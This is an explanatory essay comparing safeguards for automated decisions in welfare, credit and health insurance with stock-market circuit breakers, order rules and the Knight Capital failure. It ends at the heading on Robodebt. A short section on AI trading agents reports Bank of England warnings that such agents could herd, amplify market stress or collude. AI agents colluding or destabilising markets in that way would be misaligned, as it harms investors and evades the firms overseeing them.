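# Safeguards for automated decisions in healthcare, credit and welfare

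## Automated decisions in healthcare, credit and welfare

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that a human decision-maker uses. Health insurers use these systems to approve or refuse treatment, lenders use them to assess borrowers, and welfare agencies use them to calculate benefits and select claims to check. Most of the output is uneventful, and the concern is with adverse decisions, which refuse, cut, delay or reclaim something a person asked for or was receiving.

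Stock markets faced a related problem earlier. After the crash of October 1987, they adopted automatic trading halts and other rules for when trading got out of control. Whether similar protections can help a patient waiting for a scan or a tenant waiting for housing assistance depends largely on details such as how the software processes a form and who bears the loss when the result is wrong.

### Fixed rules, learned scores and advice

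Some systems use software to apply fixed rules that people have written in advance, such as conditions on income, number of children and rent. Anyone with the rules and the facts can repeat the calculation, which makes errors easier to find but does not ensure that the rules are sensible. Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, adjusts each monthly payment to the claimant's earnings. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* describes how the calculation counted only the wages that arrived within a month and ignored how often the employer paid. Two pay packets in one month therefore counted as a rise in income and reduced the benefit. The software worked as intended, and the government had chosen this method because it was easier to automate.

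Software errors can also disrupt automated decisions. In January 2021 the French family benefits agency updated its software for a new housing benefit formula. It later admitted delays or errors for 1 to 2 percent of roughly six million recipients, or at least 60,000 people. A caseworker found that a software error had caused one woman's €1,400 debt, but could not correct it in the system.

A learned score is derived from past cases rather than from a rule someone wrote. Developers collect cases whose outcomes they know, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and a statistical procedure finds the combination of facts that best predicts the outcome. The software uses that combination to calculate a numerical score for a new person, and the organisation chooses a cutoff that turns the score into a decision.

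A person who is given only a score has very little basis for challenging it. The Dutch government's SyRI system used people's employment, debt, education and housing records to score their risk of benefit and tax fraud, by a method the government kept secret. The relevant agency had up to two years to open an investigation into anyone SyRI flagged as a risk. According to Human Rights Watch, a Dutch court held in February 2020 that the secrecy made it impossible for people to challenge their scores, and the government stopped using the system.

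In an advisory system, an official, doctor or loan officer makes the decision after seeing the system's output. That output can come from a fixed rule or a learned score, so the categories overlap. The person's work counts as human review only if they have the authority to reach a different result from the system's. Replacing the system's output with their own decision is called an override. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An official who formally makes the decision may therefore read the whole file or just click "accept" forty times an hour.

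### One ordinary decision in each sector

When a doctor wants a patient to have an MRI scan, many insurance plans require the insurer to approve it first. The clinic sends the diagnosis, the proposed procedure and some notes. The insurer, or a contractor, runs software that checks whether the plan covers the scan and compares the request with the insurer's medical criteria. A clear match can be approved within moments. Other requests go to a nurse or doctor who works for the insurer, perhaps with a recommendation attached. After a refusal, the patient can appeal, pay privately or go without. A wrong refusal harms the patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money and slightly raises its members' premiums.

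A loan applicant enters their income, rent and employment, the lender buys a credit report from a company that collects repayment histories, and a model estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. If the estimate is below the lender's cutoff, the money may arrive the same day; otherwise the applicant is refused or offered worse terms. A loan officer may review borderline cases. The lender runs the system, though it may have bought the score from another company. A mistaken refusal falls almost entirely on the applicant, who would have repaid, while a mistaken approval hurts both sides because the lender loses money and the borrower has a debt they cannot pay.

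In welfare, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Targeted Case Reviews. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit, describes them as a check that people are getting the correct amount of Universal Credit. Each review starts with a claim that looks likely to be wrong. The department asks the claimant for documents such as bank statements, an official compares them with the claim, and the payment then stays the same, rises, falls or stops. A past overpayment becomes a debt, but some claimants gain because the reviews can also find underpayments. A claimant who does not reply can lose the benefit.

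### The UK test of a model that selects claims

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for review. The department said staff would make all the decisions. Selection was already partly automatic. *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, explains that the department used automation and data matching, which compares sets of records to find inconsistent claims.

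A few weeks before the news of the test, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply is consistent with the test largely because of the word "directly". A Targeted Case Review is formally a check on accuracy, and an official stands between the model's selection and any accusation of fraud. The difference is small for the claimant, who receives a demand for papers either way.

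Being selected for review affects claimants before any official makes a decision. CPAG reports that the DWP assumed about 30 percent of reviewed claims would be incorrect, which means about 70 percent of reviews would involve people whose claims are correct. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that more than two million people are expected to be under review by the end of the decade. At that rate, about 1.4 million of them would have correct claims. The best argument for the model is that it would reduce these unnecessary reviews if it selects claims more accurately than the present method. But if its mistakes are concentrated in one group, that group would undergo most of the unnecessary reviews.

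Nobody has measured well how heavy the burden is. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the scheme and includes interviews with 22 claimants. Big Brother Watch quotes a man who felt serious "psychological strain" under the demands for evidence. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant blames repeated reviews for wrecking her life and says the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Such accounts show that a review can do grave harm, but they cannot show how often this happens. They also concern the reviews themselves, regardless of how the claims were selected.

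The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a learned model to vet requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants who cannot wait for their first regular one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official fairness assessment, counts 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis had found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that the department had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. A statistically significant disparity means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. To judge whether it is unfair, one would also need to know how often the requests flagged in each group were wrong.

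### Wrongful refusal and wrongful approval

All these systems can make two kinds of error. A wrongful refusal denies or removes something the person should have had, such as a benefit they qualified for or a loan they would have repaid. A wrongful approval grants something that the rules or the facts did not support. When a system decides by comparing a score with a cutoff, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better information reduces both.

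A lender's cutoff for refusing loans depends on how much it stands to gain or lose. Suppose it earns *G* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on one that the borrower does not. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender's expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is positive only when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of £300 and a loss of £2,700, the cutoff is 10 percent. If 100 applicants each have a 12 percent risk of default, the lender refuses them all, although about 88 would have repaid. The model may be accurate and the refusals may make financial sense for the lender, but the formula does not include the harm to those 88 people.

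A welfare agency has targets to meet, even though it doesn't seek profit. In its reply to parliament, the department promised £14.6 billion of gross savings from work on fraud, error and debt up to the end of 2030–31. It put benefit fraud at 2.2 percent, down from a peak of 3.0 percent in the year to 2022. If the agency stops a payment by mistake, this can look like progress towards a savings target until someone reverses it, which may take a while. The outcome delay, the time between a decision and when anyone can tell whether it was right, is months or years for many loans and treatments.

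### The five parts of a safeguard

A full description of a safeguard includes what it measures, what threshold trips it, what it then does, who may lift it, and what state it leaves the system in. The measured quantity and its threshold form the trigger. The final state is called the safe state, and designers choose it so that the halt does the least harm. The table shows simplified safeguards for an exchange and an insulin pump, and an invented rule for a benefit agency.

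| | Stock exchange | Insulin pump | Benefit agency (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Fall in a share index | Glucose reading from a sensor under the skin | Share of stopped payments that officials later restore |
| Trips at | A set percentage fall in a day | A set low level, or a forecast of one | More than 10 percent in a month |
| Does | Halts trading | Suspends insulin | Blocks further automatic stops |
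| Who may lift it | The exchange, after a fixed time | The wearer, or the pump after recovery or a time limit | A named official outside the fraud team |
| Safe state | Investors keep the shares and cash they hold | A short pause, then the usual background dose | Current payments continue |

The exchange's halt is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops a system when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. A hard stop is narrower and blocks a particular action outright, such as a dose above a maximum, whereas a warning would let the user proceed. Markets also have order-handling rules, which govern how a broker or dealer must treat a customer's order. The counterpart in welfare or insurance is a rule that sets the sequence of steps required before an adverse decision takes effect. For example, it might require an agency to give notice before it stops a payment.

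### Choosing a safe state

Stopping trading is a tolerable safe state for an exchange because investors keep what they already held. Someone who urgently needs to sell can lose money by waiting, but an hour without trading does little damage to most people.

No single fallback setting on an insulin pump is safe for every kind of failure. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own. Too much from the pump can lower blood sugar enough to cause seizures or unconsciousness, while getting none can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill. If the sensor detects falling glucose, the pump should pause. If the sensor itself has failed, a long pause would be dangerous, and the pump should usually deliver a steady background dose that a clinician set beforehand, although a dose that suits an ordinary day may be too much after hard exercise.

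For a benefit agency, the word "halt" is ambiguous. It could mean stopping the payment software, which leaves people without money for food and rent, or stopping only adverse decisions, which keeps every payment running, including some that ought to end. The natural candidate for a safe state is continued payment, which keeps a benefit or service going until someone has decided the challenge to its removal. This protects the claimant in the meantime, but if the challenge fails, the taxpayer may bear the cost, or the agency may reclaim the money and leave the claimant in debt. Continued payment also doesn't help new applicants, who have no payment to continue. For them, as for someone waiting on a loan or a scan, a halt amounts to a refusal. The agency could pass such cases to staff instead, but staff can handle only a limited number, and a halt sends them all the cases at once.

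### "High-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, grades AI systems by risk. It allows "high-risk" systems but sets requirements for them on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A system can be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. It can also be classed as high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment.

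Credit and benefits fall under point 5 of Annex III, and so does part of health. As the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out, the point covers:

- systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, healthcare among them, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim these;
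- systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except for detecting financial fraud;
- systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance;
- systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients.

The final law does not clearly cover a private insurer's software for approving treatments, because approving a scan is different from pricing a policy and the insurer is not a public authority, though it may sometimes act for one. The law's recitals also exclude systems that only carry out rules people wrote, which would leave out much of the software used for ordinary benefit calculations. Human Rights Watch had read the 2021 proposal as covering simple rule-based software.

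A high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is added to the process. The European Commission gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible irregularities before a caseworker takes over. It counts as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. The British test looks much like this example, although the UK is outside the EU and the law does not bind the DWP. Some minor tools are not high-risk, such as a chatbot that only looks up an applicant's age for a caseworker, because they perform a narrow procedural task. These examples come from draft guidelines under consultation and may change.

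The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date applies to systems for credit scoring, public benefits, life and health insurance pricing and emergency triage. For AI in Annex I products, such as an insulin pump with AI dosing software, the date is 2 August 2028. The main reason for the delay was missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

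If a system is already on the market or in use when the rules for it take effect, the law applies only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old, unchanged credit model indefinitely. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

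## What stock markets introduced after the 1987 crash

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. It remains the index's largest one-day percentage fall. Many people blamed computers, and in particular the practices of portfolio insurance and program trading.

Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting losses. Suppose a pension fund with $100 million decided it had to keep at least $80 million. A simple version of the formula put three times the $20 million gap, or $60 million, in shares. If shares then fell 10 percent, the fund would be worth $94 million, the gap would shrink to $14 million, and the formula would allow only $42 million in shares. The fund would still hold $54 million in shares, so it would have to sell $12 million. If that selling pushed prices down further, it would have to sell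 again. Most funds sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, because this was quicker than selling shares in hundreds of companies.

Program trading means using a computer to buy or sell a whole basket of shares at once. Some program traders exploited price gaps between the futures market in Chicago and the stock market in New York. When futures became cheaper than the underlying shares, they bought the futures and sold the shares. In the usual account of the crash, insured funds sold futures, program traders spread the fall to New York by selling shares, and lower share prices triggered more selling under the funds' formulas. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady gave this mechanism considerable weight in January 1988.

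Economists never agreed on how much of the fall portfolio insurance explains. Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that prices fell in October 1987 in all 23 countries he compared, many of which had little computerised trading, and that the American fall was one of the smaller ones. Insured funds also accounted for only a minority of sales on the day of the crash. Their formulas probably deepened a fall that had other causes. Regulators acted before anyone had settled the question. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, as saying that the design of trading halts rested largely on "intuition and trial and error".

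### Market-wide halts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved the first market-wide circuit breakers in October 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two. These were falls of 12 and 19 percent at the time. The thresholds stayed the same as share prices rose, so by July 1996 they amounted to only 4.5 and 7 percent (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022).

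In 1997 the SEC raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. On 27 October that year the market fell 350 points, about 4.5 percent, and trading halted for the first time. It reopened after 30 minutes, and the market fell again and hit the second threshold. The industry thought such declines too small to justify stopping the market, so in 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with halts at 10, 20 and 30 percent. These thresholds proved too high in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market dropped 9 percent and rebounded without a halt.

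The present rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, halt trading based on how far the S&P 500, a broad index of large companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent or 13 percent halts trading for 15 minutes, but each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. The SEC and the exchanges took 24 years to arrive at these thresholds, in good part because earlier rules used a fixed number of points while the market kept growing.

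### Automatic execution of small orders

During the crash many small investors could not trade because they could not reach a dealer. On Nasdaq, which had no trading floor, dealers known as market makers quoted prices at which they would buy and sell, and brokers dealt with them by phone or screen. Since 1984 a computer system had automatically filled small orders at the best quoted price, and it was meant to keep doing so on busy days. But dealers took part voluntarily, and in October 1987 many of them withdrew. Their customers had to use the telephone instead, when it was already hard to get through.

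From 30 June 1988, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body responsible for Nasdaq, required all its market makers to participate. The suspension for a dealer who stopped quoting without an excuse rose from two days to twenty business days.

The SEC later investigated what happened to this protection. Some trading firms discovered they could use the system to trade at a dealer's price just after news broke, before the dealer had updated it. The dealers lost money and asked the NASD for relief. Between 1987 and 1994, 39 of the 49 members of the NASD's Trading Committee came from market-making firms. The number of shares a dealer had to trade through the system fell from as many as 5,000 in 1988 to 500 in 1993. The NASD also got permission for a 15-second delay between trades but set it at 20 seconds without telling the SEC, whose staff discovered the difference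 during the investigation.

The dealers had a legitimate complaint, since the system was meant for small investors and professionals were using it to exploit quotes that dealers were slow to update. But the dealers bore the cost of the protection and also had most of the say over its rules, and they kept weakening it until the SEC restored a minimum of 1,000 shares in 1995.

### Making dealers show better prices

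A dealer earns the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Until May 1994 most Nasdaq dealers by convention quoted many stocks only in even eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread on those stocks at 25 cents or more when 12.5 cents was possible. The SEC's investigators established this from more than 18 million quote updates, traders' testimony and taped calls. On Instinet, a private trading system closed to ordinary investors, the same dealers quoted odd eighths freely.

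The SEC responded with its order-handling rules in 1996. Suppose a dealer offers to buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20.50, and a customer places a limit order to buy at $20.25 or less. Before the rules, the dealer could keep this order to itself. Under the Display Rule, the dealer must immediately, and normally within 30 seconds, show the $20.25 bid to the whole market, fill the order, or pass it to someone who will show it. A seller can then get $20.25 instead of $20. According to the SEC's *Order Execution Obligations* (1996), a second change required dealers to publish any better prices they were quoting privately on certain electronic networks.

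Dealers had two reasons to hide customers' limit orders. Hiding an order let a dealer wait to see whether it could profit by filling the order itself, and displaying one narrowed the spread from which the dealer earned money. The SEC's *Report Concerning Display of Customer Limit Orders* (2000) found that Nasdaq spreads fell 30 percent after the rules, and attributed more than half of the fall to the Display Rule. *The Effect of the SEC's Order-Handling Rules on Nasdaq* (McInish, Van Ness and Van Ness, 1998) also found that spreads fell, but that volatility, the size of price swings, fell only for the first group of stocks to come under the rules and not for the two later groups. The rules therefore made trading cheaper, but there is much less reason to think that they reduced volatility.

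Compliance depended heavily on whether software or a trader handled the order. Properly programmed systems displayed nearly all eligible orders. SEC staff found violations in 92, 58 and 46 percent of the orders they sampled at three large dealers where traders handled much of the volume by hand. At another firm, traders switched off the automatic display for a whole day, and one of them failed to display 83 percent of eligible orders properly. An employee elsewhere switched it off for several months without the firm noticing. Programming faults also caused apparent violation rates of 19 and 11 percent at two firms. These figures come from inspection samples, and the records were too poor to calculate a rate for the whole market. Still, the people overriding the software had a financial reason to treat customers worse than it did, which matters for any rule that relies on human intervention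 to protect someone.

### Price bands and cancelled trades

In the 2010 flash crash some shares fell much further than the index, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those just before the crash. They chose the 60 percent threshold after the event, so traders could not have known which trades would stand. Later that year the SEC approved rules that set in advance how far from the normal price a trade must be before an exchange may cancel it as clearly erroneous. Cancelling a trade reverses it unusually completely, because the buyer gets the money back and the seller gets the shares back.

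Exchanges also began to halt trading in single stocks. As Moise (2023) describes, the first version stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. It halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of one erroneous trade, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. Price bands replaced it from 2013. A stock can now trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent either way for large stocks. If the quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. The bands therefore tend to block a single mistaken order without stopping everyone else from trading.

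### Checks on orders before they reach the market

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, whereas trading halts and price bands act on prices after orders have arrived. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that seem to duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

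Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on any trading venue. The venues must have a similar power over the orders they hold. A kill function cannot undo completed trades, so its value depends on how soon somebody uses it.

### The Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital was an American broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the market access rule began to apply, it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

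Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending small orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could still start, but it would not stop sending orders when the customer's order was complete.

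In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. It reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Over several days, technicians installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the last server. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one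 attempt, they removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so the error gave other investors better or worse prices.

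| Where a control could have stopped it | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Installing the code | No second check and no written procedure |
| Before the market opened | 97 emails that nobody had to read |
| Orders leaving the router | No comparison with the orders coming in; a price cap that did not apply to these orders |
| Total exposure | A $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, with no link to anything that could block orders |
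| Monitoring | A screen that showed positions but not their limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged on busy days |
| Response | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

Some of these controls would have cost very little. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had assessed its own compliance, but largely by listing the controls it already had and confirming that they worked. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask what else could send out bad orders.

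The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. A market-wide halt could not have helped, because the index was nowhere near the threshold for triggering one. The market access rule did address the problem and was already in force. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate under it five months before the trading failure. The certificate mentioned "processes" to comply with the rule but, because of a drafting error he did not notice, did not state that Knight's controls complied.

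### What the March 2020 halts achieved

The market did not hit the 7 percent threshold until the start of the covid-19 pandemic, when it did so on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended, and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges also credited the halts with easing the pressure. In both cases exchanges were assessing their own safeguard, although the working group examined a lot of data.

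The SEC agreed that the mechanism had worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading in time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the SEC called the evidence on the halts' effect on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came one second after it, which left little earlier trading for comparison. Prices also tend to swing most at the opening and then settle during the morning, with or without a halt. In some stocks, volatility seems to have risen after the halts. The SEC found that the halts had done no apparent harm and made the mechanism permanent.

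That seems about right. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending two days later, and four halts are far too few to separate their effects from those of such measures. Chen, who is more sceptical, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold, and told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without a halt.

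### The magnet effect

A halt might even speed up the price fall that triggers it, which is known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market that had a circuit breaker with one that did not. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, whatever the news. The risk of being stuck with them grows as the price nears the threshold, so some investors sell earlier than they otherwise would. The price has to drop to attract buyers, which brings it closer to the threshold and gives other investors the same reason to sell.

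They then looked at trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the next halt. As that distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating pace, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume increased, as the model predicts. However, a market that has fallen nearly 7 percent in a day is already in serious trouble, and a panic would probably produce much the same pattern without any halt. The data are therefore consistent with the magnet effect but don't isolate it. In the model, halts can still leave investors better off when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

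The working group found no magnet effect in March 2020. On all four days the index kept falling after trading resumed, with losses reaching between 8 and 12.2 percent, and the group reasoned that it had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. This is a weak test, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall as they approach a halt, which is hard to judge from the level they reach afterwards.

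*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) provides better evidence against the idea that traders rush to trade before the price reaches a limit. In 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues, trading became slower and less aggressive as the price neared the limit, and falling prices began to recover. The result was the same whether or not the venue disclosed its limits, although traders who do not know a limit are unlikely to rush to beat it.

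China, by contrast, scrapped its market-wide circuit breaker after it tripped on two of its first four days in January 2016. The first threshold was 5 percent, and the second, at 7 percent, closed the market for the day. American advisers who studied the episode saw selling pressure rise as the market neared 7 percent. They recommended raising the first US threshold to 10 percent, but the SEC did not do so. Chinese stocks also have individual daily price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, for a small group of stocks that reached their upper limits, the pull of the limit on prices grew six-fold on one measure as the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt.

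These results can all be true. The interruptions in Clapham's sample were brief, whereas Chinese investors faced the closure of the whole market for the rest of the day. If people sell because they fear being unable to sell later, a brief pause should cause much less selling than a long one. The threshold matters too, and Chen advises setting it wider where prices normally swing more, as they do in China. He also advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, because a large fall in prices can simply be a response to bad news.

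### AI trading agents

In 2026 the Bank of England returned to the worry of 1987, that many computers following similar instructions will all sell at once. In the speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same prompts or events. She suggested possible guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research for now.

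Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported in September that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wanted an AI kill switch before formal rules arrive. In November, Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that trading agents might also collude. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the committee, in its assessment that month, considered what could happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information.

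These are forecasts, and there is little experience yet to check them against. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The existing rules halt trading after a 7 percent fall whatever the cause, but a kill switch for AI would need a more complicated trigger, because someone would have to establish that faulty models were causing the fall.

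### What makes a halt workable

A market-wide trading halt depends on the S&P 500, a public index whose level at any moment is undisputed. The working group preferred an index to any single traded product because one large order can briefly distort a product's price. However, the company that calculates the index had no fully independent backup in 2020, and it committed to arranging one. No comparable, continuously updated figure exists for wrongful refusals of benefits or treatment.

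Someone must also be able to stop everything at once. American exchanges are separate businesses, but they coordinate their rules so that trading halts take effect on all of them together. On each of the four days in March 2020 when trading halted, the exchanges opened a joint call with regulators before the threshold was reached. Some options still traded after the halts began, and the exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 of those trades.

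The pause has to be short and do little harm to the people it affects. Investors in a halted market keep what they hold, and they know that trading can resume after 15 minutes. If Chen's model is right, a longer or open-ended halt would give them more reason to sell before it starts.

Exchanges have procedures for restarting trading after a halt, and they rehearse them. Each stock reopens with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and sets a single price. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have resumed five minutes before shares do, to give investors some idea of what prices to expect. The industry tests its halt messages four times a year, and large firms must take part at least once and report any message they could not process. After a real halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis. The 20 percent halt has never been used. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse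 the morning after one, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the four real halts, and tested it successfully that September.

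## Why wrongful automated decisions go unnoticed for longer

A public index can trigger a trading halt, but no such index exists for wrongful refusals and false debts, so someone has to discover each mistake separately. Knight Capital learned within the hour that its software had gone wrong because it was losing its own money. An agency or lender that wrongly turns people down usually loses little, and the people harmed often cannot tell that anything unusual has happened.

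### Scattered victims

When an agency refuses a claim, the claimant sees only their own refusal letter. The letter may not mention that software was involved, and the claimant cannot tell whether thousands of others received the same one that week. Many will assume they misunderstood the rules or made a mistake on a form.

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes an extreme case. In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to find fraud in unemployment insurance. Over two years it accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement, and the state demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. People who were falsely accused could know this about their own case, but not that nearly all the other accusations were false too. The computer-generated notices also led people to admit fraud by accident, and an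 accidental admission looks like a correct decision in an agency's records.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Even an organisation that wants to find its mistakes may have to wait. A lender does not learn that it should have refused a loan until the borrower stops paying, which can take a year or more. If it uses a faulty scoring model to decide 10,000 applications a month and needs 12 months to judge the results, it will have made 120,000 decisions before it can properly assess the first month's. Lenders shorten this delay by watching for early missed payments, but these are only a rough guide to who will eventually default.

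In healthcare, a wrongful decision can take longer to surface and be harder to confirm. If a patient is found to have advanced cancer two years after an insurer refused a scan, the scan might have led to an early diagnosis, or it might have shown nothing at the time. Welfare decisions should be easier to check, since payslips and bank statements exist from the start. But someone has to look at them, and after a few years the claimant may no longer have them.

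### Outcomes that never arrive

A refused borrower cannot show that they would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a past case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and labels are selective when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those borrowers default. The defaults show the lender which approvals were wrong, so it can report that 95 percent were sound. But it can't tell how many of its 300 refusals were wrong, because its records would be the same whether 30 or 270 of those applicants would have repaid. If it trains its next model only on the loans it made, that model will also have little information about the kinds of people the lender refused.

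A lender can approve a random sample of applicants below its cutoff to see whether they repay, but this costs money. Lending to all 100 refused applicants in the earlier example, each with a 12 percent risk of default, would lose the lender about £6,000 on average. A cheaper method is to check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those loans may have had different terms, and some applicants will not have found a loan anywhere.

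If a welfare agency reviews only the claims that a model selects, it finds out how many of those were wrong but learns nothing about the rest. It cannot tell whether the model selected well unless it also reviews some claims at random.

### The visibility formula

A simple formula gives a sense of how much wrongful refusal an organisation can fail to notice:

Visible errors per month = *D* × *w* × *a* × *s*

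Here *D* is the number of adverse decisions, *w* the share that are wrong, *a* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed and enter the records. If 20 percent of 10,000 adverse decisions are wrong, 2,000 people are wronged. If 2 percent of them appeal, and half of those 40 appeals succeed and are recorded, the agency sees 20 errors. A manager who divides 20 by 10,000 gets an error rate of 0.2 percent, when the true rate is a hundred times higher.

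The number of errors found through appeals can also stay flat while the harm grows. If the share of wrong decisions doubles to 40 percent, and a more confusing letter halves the share of people who appeal, the agency still sees 20 errors. Any automatic alarm that relies on successful appeals has this weakness. The agency also cannot estimate the total number of errors from the appeals it receives, because people who appeal tend to have more at stake, better records or someone to help them.

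The real proportion can be much smaller than in this example. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on Australian social services, puts the share of errors in the Robodebt debt scheme that tribunals corrected at 0.05 percent. At that rate, 2,000 wrong decisions would produce one visible correction.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

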